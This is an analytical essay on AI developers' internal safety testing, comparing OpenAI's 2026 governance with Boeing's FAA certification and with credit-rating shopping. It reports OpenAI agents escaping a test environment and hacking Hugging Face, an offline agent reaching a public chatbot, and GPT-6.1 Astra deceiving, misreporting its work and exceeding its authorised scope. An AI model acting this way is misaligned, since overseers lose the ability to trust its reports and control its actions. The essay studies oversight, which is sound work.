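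In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Constantin (2026) first repeated the newspaper's account in *OpenAI preparedness team*, then added the denial and acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

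The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggested. In both, senior staff take responsibility for separate subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that these leads all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, and it still calls the arrangement a team. The objection in Constantin's original article was that no single team now had the whole picture, which could matter when dangers combine. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model good at both hacking and long independent work could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Separate leads could miss such combinations unless Jain, or someone else with enough time and authority, looks at their results together.

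### Shorter tests

In April 2025, shortly before Candela's announcement, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 and that one current tester called the change "reckless".

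OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete the company's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and suggested it wasn't "very fair" to say testing had been reduced. Johannes Heidecke, then a leader of OpenAI's safety work, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The company's new framework, published four days after the newspaper's report, gave automation a formal role. Every covered model goes through automated tests before release, and the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by human experts, if it wants more evidence.

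This reasonably answers part of the criticism. A computer can run hundreds of hacking tasks overnight. OpenAI was also releasing models more often, with less new training behind each one, so the comparison with GPT-4 may be somewhat unfair. But more computers don't speed up all of the work. Novices need time to try out a model's instructions in a laboratory, and people have to read test records to understand why a model failed. Having less time for this work tends to make a model look safer, as most shortcuts in testing do.

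Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, broadly welcomed the 2025 framework but accused OpenAI of quietly dropping an earlier promise to test models fine-tuned for risky subjects such as bioengineering. The framework gives fine-tuning only as an example of what testers should do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone could then modify).

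OpenAI also influences which models get a full public report. In the same week, it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

### Who can stop a release

Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to launch a model and how much remaining risk to accept. The company's leadership appoints the chair and members of the Safety Advisory Group to renewable one-year terms. The group can't "filibuster" a launch, because the leadership may decide without it. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still referred readers to these rules.

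Only the board can overrule the chief executive, but its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on this committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024. By September he had left, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. That made the committee more independent of management, but it still relies on the company's staff for most of its information about models.

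The people who run the tests are several steps away from the decision. In July 2026 Heidecke left and Jain took over, temporarily at first. She was to report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that combining research and safety would give safety staff an earlier say in how OpenAI develops and launches models.

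Chen has a point, because a safety researcher who joins a project early may be able to fix a problem that she could only complain about at the end. But if she concludes that the model isn't ready, her objection goes to an executive who is also responsible for the research.

Chief executives normally have the final say, and giving the Safety Advisory Group a veto might not change much while the leadership chose its members. Under the framework, OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. A chief executive who ignored a warning would therefore have to expect some staff to find out.

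The company can also rewrite its rules. The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to stop developing a model with Critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When Astra approached the threshold in August 2026, OpenAI was still working on the new version, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI said it was applying tougher safeguards than before. Even so, a developer that revises its rules just as they start to restrict it can make them fit its plans.

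### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that OpenAI's internal testers have influence is the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned for October 2026 in ChatGPT and Codex. On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the release because the model had failed to meet its safety and alignment standards in internal tests.

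Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. Jain also said it exceeded what OpenAI calls its scope authorisation by continuing tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

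The model was better than its predecessor in another respect, which Jain called "model laziness". ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that she told journalists there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and getting it to persist when it meets obstacles. A team looking for an excuse to launch could have presented the model's overstepping as a necessary trade-off for greater persistence.

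OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to go ahead with the flagship model. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. Its annual revenue was about $40 billion in August, while Anthropic's had already reached $47 billion in May, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Cancelling the model also risked bad publicity about deceptive AI just before the company's main event for developers. OpenAI's own staff had found the problems, not an outside evaluator or a regulator.

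The tests measured alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, rather than dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's decision to cancel the release therefore shows that its staff can stop a launch for reasons other than a model crossing a capability threshold.

But the defects would also have annoyed customers, who don't want an agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman described the decision as a normal part of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI could also recover some of its investment by training the same base model further. The conflict of interest would be stronger if a model pleased its users and endangered only other people, for example by making it easier to build a biological weapon.

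It was also easy to see that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than the model it would replace, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than a month earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra itself more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A company that mainly checks whether each model is worse than the last may overlook a danger that both share.

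OpenAI's other pauses that summer are harder to credit to its evaluators, because both followed actual incidents, and a company can ignore a warning more easily than an incident. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models and for longer on its largest planned run. It was responding partly to early test results for Astra and partly to the attack on Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security caused "significant costs and delays" to research. In September, the company paused training again after an agent that should have been offline reached a public chatbot.

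### Safety cases and reviews

By November 2026, OpenAI had added two formal safety reviews. A model must pass one before it moves from research to use by employees, and the other before its public release. Both reviews cover the model and its safeguards. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, which leaves the company free to decide which cases those bodies examine.

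OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a risk is acceptably low. The aviation and nuclear industries already use them. In September, OpenAI called safety cases for AI an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching those industries' rigor would be hard, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Its guidelines at that point covered only reinforcement learning, not the decision to release a model. They called for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and for staff to raise objections before a run begins.

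Requiring a safety case, an argument that a model is safe enough to launch, could weaken the incentive to test badly. A weak test helps a launch that goes ahead unless someone finds a danger, but it should leave a safety case incomplete. How much this helps depends on who judges the case, because a reviewer who wants the launch may accept a low score as proof of safety without asking how hard the testers tried.

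OpenAI applied similar reasoning to monitoring in August. When an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. Mint reports that in the September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, staff took much longer than it allowed. OpenAI disclosed the timing, which let outsiders compare the rule with what happened.

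### How many warnings did OpenAI ignore?

The cancelled launch shows that OpenAI's leadership has let internal tests stop a release at least once. Outsiders can't tell from it how often the leadership ignores such tests, because a launch that goes ahead despite a warning normally looks like any other launch.

In a hypothetical example, a company's staff give it 10 serious warnings in a year, and it has a 10% chance of acting on each one, independently of the others. It then has a 65% chance of acting on at least one. So a company that ignores nine out of ten warnings on average could still point to a cancelled launch or a pause in about two years out of three.

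OpenAI paused or cancelled something at least three times in August and September 2026, which is stronger evidence that it listens to warnings than a single stop would be. But a company that acted on a tenth of its warnings would have a 7% chance of stopping three or more times if it received 10 warnings, and a 59% chance if it received 30. Without knowing the number of warnings, we can't tell whether a company that stopped three times usually listens, or seldom listens but receives many warnings.

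The calculation treats all warnings alike, but a company may sensibly act on the most serious ones and dismiss trivial ones, even if the share it acts on looks low. It could also keep the number of warnings down. Testers given only a few days may find nothing to warn about, and an employee who expects the leadership to overrule her may not write a memo. The company could then truthfully say that it had acted on every warning it received.

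OpenAI already promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions, so it could supply some of the missing information by publishing how often the group advised delay or stronger safeguards and how often the leadership disagreed. These figures would not include warnings that a manager dismissed before they reached the group.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, within days of cancelling the launch, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development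 so that safety work can catch up.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a public note on 9 October, it said there had been a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It didn't say publicly what information they had mishandled, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

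The researchers gave separate accounts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

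On 8 October they published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which The Indian Express (2026) quotes. They wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that were integral to the job until the week before. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. According to thezvi, they also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI's research leaders told staff that they strongly agreed with the recommendations.

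Both sides agree that the three researchers had worked on safety, that OpenAI dismissed them, and that their contact with an outside evaluator was an issue, though OpenAI says it was not the only one. They disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether OpenAI's stated reasons were the real ones.

The researchers' earlier public statements fit either account. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. OpenAI employed them while they said these things, which supports its claim that it tolerates criticism. But a company may tolerate criticism for a while and then stop.

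### What employees may tell an evaluator

The dismissals could affect other employees even if OpenAI's account is correct. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure which conversations are safe. They may therefore tell evaluators too little, which usually carries no risk to them, rather than risk their jobs by disclosing too much.

An evaluator might ask an engineer for the records of one training run when she knows that another run, which he has never heard of, went much worse. Before October she might have mentioned it. Now, without lying or being told by OpenAI to conceal anything, she may send exactly what he asked for or pass the question to a lawyer, and he will write his report without knowing about the other run.

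There is also a case for strict enforcement. Outside evaluators may see unreleased models, security weaknesses and customers' data, and a developer that can't trust its own staff with such material has good reason to admit fewer outsiders. If the three did mishandle sensitive information, overlooking it might have made it harder for outside evaluators to get access later. Strict enforcement also need not frighten employees, as long as they know the rules.

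The effect is hard to measure because nobody records what employees decide not to say. thezvi noted that OpenAI's current staff had not commented on the dismissals, but they could have been afraid, following legal advice or unsure what had happened.

In November, OpenAI signed METR as one of four outside assessors. The researchers had feared, among other things, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but so far it has not. The agreements give assessors access to internal systems and documents and let them talk with the engineers and researchers who do the work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A written list of what staff may share would protect an engineer who wants to mention another training run in those discussions. It would also make it easier for OpenAI to show that someone had broken the rules.

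## Boeing employees who certify Boeing aircraft

Some Boeing engineers also decide, on the US government's behalf, whether Boeing's aircraft meet federal safety rules. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and led to several investigations of this arrangement. The investigators obtained internal emails, test data and a staff survey, the kind of evidence outsiders mostly lack about OpenAI.

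### How delegation works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it in the United States. The law lets the FAA delegate much of the checking to qualified people outside the agency. Since 2009, Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a unit of its own employees makes findings on the FAA's behalf.

The fullest account is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it is harsh on Boeing and the FAA, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own documents.

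The FAA publishes the standards that aircraft must meet. For each new model, it decides which parts of the certification work to keep and which to delegate to Boeing. Boeing's ordinary engineers run tests and analyses to show that the design complies. For delegated work, an authorised representative, who is also a Boeing employee, examines this evidence and decides whether the design meets the standard. The FAA then reviews the representatives' work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues a type certificate for the design. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate.

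The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep anything novel or critical to safety. But the share it delegates can grow during a project. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

Boeing appoints, pays and supervises the representatives. Under the previous system, the FAA appointed representatives individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The ODA put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA, partly to reduce the number of enquiries reaching the agency's specialists. One engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer exists.

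Boeing had about 1,500 representatives when outside experts reviewed the system in 2019. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or one engineer for about every 60 representatives.

The representatives had some protection from pressure even then. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, Boeing agreed that the two most senior people in its ODA unit would not advocate for the company. The settlement covered 13 enforcement cases. Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the terms; its gross profits from 2010 to 2015 were more than $80 billion. The FAA could also remove a representative who did the job badly, but it seldom did. In one case under the older system, it took more than three years to act on its concerns about an engineer.

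### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA could not do all this work itself. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, an article on the travel blog View from the Wing, compares roughly 400 FAA certification engineers with at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. Someone who has spent years on a flight-control system also knows things about it that an inspector would struggle to learn from documents. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years.

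Flying became far safer during that time. In August 2018, the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018.

This record shows that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation, but not that delegation made it safer. Boeing's ODA existed for only about half of the 20 years, and pilot training, maintenance and many other things also affect the death rate. The US figures also exclude both MAX crashes, because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian.

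### Evidence of pressure

In November 2016, with certification of the MAX well under way, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of the respondents, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew about the survey but dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue.

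The survey measured perceived pressure, not how often employees changed a finding. The committee says in one place that the 39% had "experienced" pressure and in another that they perceived "potential" pressure. The true share could be higher, because employees who fear retaliation may not trust a company survey. The survey also couldn't detect the unconscious bias that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues describe in auditors, since people can't report a bias they haven't noticed.

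Some of the enforcement cases behind the 2015 settlement agreement involved Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA but had represented Boeing instead. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA commissioned after the crashes, also reported signs of undue pressure on employees representing the FAA and suggested that conflicting priorities might be the cause.

The episode on the MAX that most clearly involved Boeing's commercial interests concerned software called MCAS. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added MCAS to push the nose down automatically when those conditions arose. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the software repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

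In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was a new function. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed. The committee found no evidence that the representative told the FAA about these discussions.

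Boeing later told the committee that the meeting had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. But according to the minutes, Boeing would use that name internally and call the system an addition to Speed Trim externally. The minutes make the commercial motive clear but don't show whether anyone pressured the representative, who may have thought the description was reasonable.

Pressure can also affect the regulator. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought external pressure, such as from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff took part, so the figure may not be representative.

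A former FAA engineer gave the committee an example from the certification of an earlier Boeing aircraft, the 787. Another FAA engineer had proposed enclosing the plane's lithium batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. FAA managers didn't support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which concluded that the batteries complied without a container. After battery incidents on two aircraft in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and required a container.

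### Information that never reached the FAA

In several of the most serious failures on the MAX, authorised representatives knew about problems and didn't tell the FAA, often because no rule required them to. Pressure isn't needed to explain these failures.

In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Several representatives knew about the test, but the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

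In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two relevant sensors at a time. Colleagues largely dismissed the question. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, a representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing concluded that there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Neither concern reached the FAA.

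These were two of the main faults behind the crashes, and Boeing's representatives had raised both before the MAX carried its first paying passengers in May 2017. That strongly supports the claim that company employees know things the regulator does not. But the FAA could benefit from that knowledge only if the employees passed it on.

Boeing also failed to tell the FAA's Boeing oversight office about a major change to MCAS. In March 2016, it redesigned the software to move the tail surface further at low speeds. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Some FAA test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected their flight tests, but they didn't tell the other offices.

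Most MAX aircraft also lacked a working warning light to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed. At least one representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft in this condition in 2017 and 2018 and didn't tell the FAA. Unlike some of the other omissions, this one concerned a clear breach of the approved design, which included a working alert.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing followed the established certification process for the MAX, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes still led to a significant misunderstanding. The failure is more worrying in one respect because employees could follow the process and still leave the regulator unaware of the aircraft's most dangerous feature.

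Pressure and missing information need different remedies. Protection from retaliation helps a representative who wants to report a problem but is afraid to. It helps much less if she has no duty to report the problem, has heard a plausible answer from her colleagues and normally communicates with the FAA through Boeing's managers. In that case she needs a way to contact the FAA directly and a rule about what to report. The two problems can overlap, because a representative who is worried about her job may be relieved that no rule requires her to report the problem.

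### Changes since the crashes

Congress addressed both problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act bars supervisors at large aircraft manufacturers from interfering with authorised employees' certification work and requires the FAA to approve new appointees. It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs, including systems that act on the flight controls without a pilot's command.

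By 2021, the FAA had taken steps to deal with undue pressure at Boeing, but the inspector general concluded in an audit that year, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, that it was still unclear whether the agency's oversight could identify future high-risk problems there. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

The act also required an independent review of Boeing's ODA unit and safety culture. The expert panel examined more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys, and drew on over 250 interviews. It published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel found that Boeing's restructuring of the unit's management had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that retaliation was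 still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and the ranking of employees for furloughs (temporary layoffs).

That gap is hard to close while Boeing remains the employer. A manager can punish a representative without overruling her finding or even mentioning it, by giving her a smaller raise the following year and citing another reason. Koenig (2024), who covered the panel's findings for the Associated Press, reported that employees responsible for checking Boeing's planes doubted that they could raise issues without fear of retaliation. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA agreed with them all, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

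Quality problems continued in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Fortune (2025) reports that the FAA sought $3.1 million in fines for this and other alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024.

The FAA nevertheless began to return some of the authority it had taken from Boeing. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. According to View from the Wing's account of the inspector general's criticism, a 2023 attempt to restore this authority relied on only three inspections for the 787. The second attempt was more careful. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft of both models on alternating weeks, as the FAA (2025) had announced. In July 2026, after the two sets of inspectors had reported comparable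 findings for eight months, the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all aircraft of both models.

By alternating weeks, the FAA could compare a company's inspectors with the government's unusually directly. But Boeing's inspectors had good reason to be strict, because they knew the FAA was watching and that Boeing's authority depended on the outcome. The comparison also covered only whether finished aircraft matched the approved design. An inspector could have correctly passed an aircraft with the original MCAS, because the fault was in the design. The results are therefore weak evidence of how independently Boeing's representatives judge new designs.

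### How AI developers' testers differ

OpenAI appoints and pays its internal testers, as Boeing does its representatives, but the testers don't act for a regulator. OpenAI's chief executive can decide to launch a model, while Boeing's can't put a new aircraft into service without the FAA's certificate. The FAA can also take delegated work back from Boeing, as it did in 2019 and 2022. OpenAI's testers have only the authority that OpenAI gives them, so no outside body can withdraw it.

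Boeing's representatives also apply a published standard that the company can't rewrite, so a representative under pressure can point to the rule. An AI developer, by contrast, sets its own capability thresholds and can revise them as a model approaches one. But a detailed standard can also become an excuse for ignoring a danger. In 2016, Boeing set aside a correct warning about MCAS because it found no violation of a requirement. An AI developer's testers may have more freedom to act on a danger that no rule covers, if the company's leaders listen.

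The regulator's role also affects what employees can safely tell outsiders. The FAA's representatives at Boeing are reporting to the agency they represent when they take a concern to it, but an OpenAI researcher who takes one to METR is sharing his employer's information with another organisation, and OpenAI decides whether he was allowed to.

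## Credit ratings and vehicle emissions tests

An AI developer that wants an outside safety evaluation usually chooses the evaluator. Bond issuers likewise choose the agencies that rate their bonds, and drivers choose the station that tests their car's emissions. Economists have measured how the customer's choice affects the results in both markets.

Evaluator shopping, which means choosing among evaluators or their results for the most favourable finding, can distort results through selection or catering. In selection, every evaluator reports honestly, but the company publishes only the report it likes best. In catering, evaluators become more lenient to win or keep customers. Requiring companies to publish every report would stop selection but do much less about catering, because the extra reports would be lenient too.

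### The best of several honest results

Suppose three unbiased evaluators measure the safety of a company's product, each with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. The errors would tend to cancel out if the company published all three results, but publishing only the most favourable one overstates the product's safety by 0.85 points on average.

The figure follows from the gaps between the results. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), any two results differ by 1.128 standard deviations on average. Three results form three pairs, and the three gaps always add up to twice the distance between the lowest and highest result, so that distance averages 3 × 1.128 ÷ 2 = 1.69 standard deviations. Errors in either direction are equally likely, so the highest result is on average half that distance, or 0.85 standard deviations, above the truth.

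| Evaluators asked | Average error of the best result, independent errors | Average error if evaluators share half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 |

The right-hand column covers evaluators who share some of their errors, for example because they all use the same flawed test. The company then gains less by shopping among them, but readers also gain less from seeing every result, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the evaluators make.

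A reader can correct the published result by subtracting 0.85, but only if they know that the company asked three evaluators. A company can also select among its own results, for example by entering several versions of a model on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best score.

Catering adds to the error. If each of the three evaluators also shifts its score half a point in the company's favour, the best result is 1.35 points too high on average. Publishing all three results and averaging them would remove 0.85 of that and leave 0.5.

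### Why complex products make shopping easier

A credit rating is a grade, from AAA down to D, for how likely a borrower is to repay. A better grade lowers the interest the borrower pays, and many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold only bonds rated BBB− or better, known as investment grade. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. They get most of their income from the companies they rate, an auditee-pays model that the industry calls "issuer-pays".

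In 2009, the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp published a model in which agencies always report honestly, but issuers choose which ratings to publish and some investors don't allow for this choice. The bias in published ratings then grows with the complexity of the product. Honest agencies give nearly the same rating to a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by asking a second agency. Agencies disagree more about a complex product, so the best of their ratings is further from the truth and more worth paying for. In the arithmetic above, doubling the standard deviation of the errors doubles the bias from picking the best of three, to 1.69. More agencies make the problem worse by giving issuers more ratings to choose from.

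*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) added catering, in which an agency inflates a rating to win the issuer's business. In the model, half of all investments are good and never default, and half are bad and sometimes do. An agency receives a private, imperfect signal of an investment's quality and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating, and it never pays for a bad one. Sophisticated investors allow for the agency's motives, while trusting investors take its ratings at face value. If the investment defaults, investors learn whether the agency ignored a bad signal and, if it did, disregard its later ratings.

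An agency with a bad signal therefore compares its fee with the future business it might lose. Write *e* for the chance that the signal is right, *d* for the chance that a bad investment defaults and *R* for the value of the future business. Inflating the rating costs the agency

*e* × *d* × *R*

on average, and it inflates the rating if the fee is higher than that. Take some invented figures. If the signal is right 80% of the time, bad investments default 25% of the time and future business is worth $10 million, the expected loss is $2 million. In a boom, when only 10% of bad investments default, it falls to $800,000. A fee of $1 million would then be enough to buy a good rating, although it wasn't before.

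Ratings inflation is also more likely when investors are trusting, because issuers will pay more for a good rating that investors believe. Large and regular customers increase the risk too, because their business is worth more to the agency. Better methods have mixed effects in the model, because a more precise signal makes a good rating more valuable but also makes an agency that ignores its signal more likely to get caught.

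Competition between rating agencies can make outcomes worse because issuers can choose which ratings to publish. Suppose an investment is bad and each honest agency independently has a 20% chance of mistaking it for a good one. With one agency, the issuer has a 20% chance of getting a good rating. With two, it has a 36% chance of getting at least one good rating, and it can hide a bad one. In a model by Bolton and colleagues, two honest agencies produced a worse outcome for the market as a whole than one, even though two ratings contain more information. Two honest agencies were still better than one that inflated its ratings, but that comparison arises in the model only when few investors are trusting.

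In the model, an agency has no reason to inflate a rating if the issuer pays before seeing it. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement along these lines with the three main agencies, reportedly for three years and only for complex products. Issuers could still suppress ratings they had paid for, so Bolton and colleagues also wanted agencies to publish every rating automatically. But an agency that is paid whatever it reports has less reason to spend money on careful work, so they thought a regulator should check the agencies' methods as well.

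Two assumptions affect how far the model can be trusted. The first is that investors can tell after a default exactly what the agency believed, which Bolton and colleagues themselves call somewhat extreme. The second is that agencies never rate a product without the issuer's cooperation. Agencies routinely rate ordinary corporate bonds without it, which helped researchers separate selection from catering.

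### When S&P began charging issuers

Rating agencies used to charge investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in July 1974, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. For four years, the two largest agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category. The increase cut the interest rate on the bonds by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which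 saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

Safer bonds are unlikely to explain S&P's higher ratings, because Moody's would have raised its ratings of the same bonds too. S&P also raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating or probably paid higher fees. One would expect this if S&P was pleasing its new customers.

But a higher rating can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same change and finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits for the companies. The paper suggests this is because a contract with the issuer gives the agency better access to private information. If so, S&P may have raised some ratings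 because it learned good news.

Both effects could have occurred, since borrowers have good reason to share good news and may withhold bad news. The 2014 result weakens the case that having issuers pay for ratings made them worse overall. AI evaluators face a similar trade-off, because the organisation that can give them the most information is the one they are judging.

Charging investors does not remove the conflict either. Some investors want risky bonds to be rated highly, because regulations then let them hold less capital against those bonds while they collect the higher interest. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

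### When Fitch became a serious competitor

For decades, Moody's and S&P had little competition in rating corporate bonds. Then Fitch expanded, partly by buying other agencies. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied widely between industries. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this variation to study how Moody's and S&P responded from 1995 to 2006.

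The other two agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share, one standard deviation, was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. When the researchers compared each company only with itself over time and accounted for its finances, the figure fell to about one in nine and was only weakly significant. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

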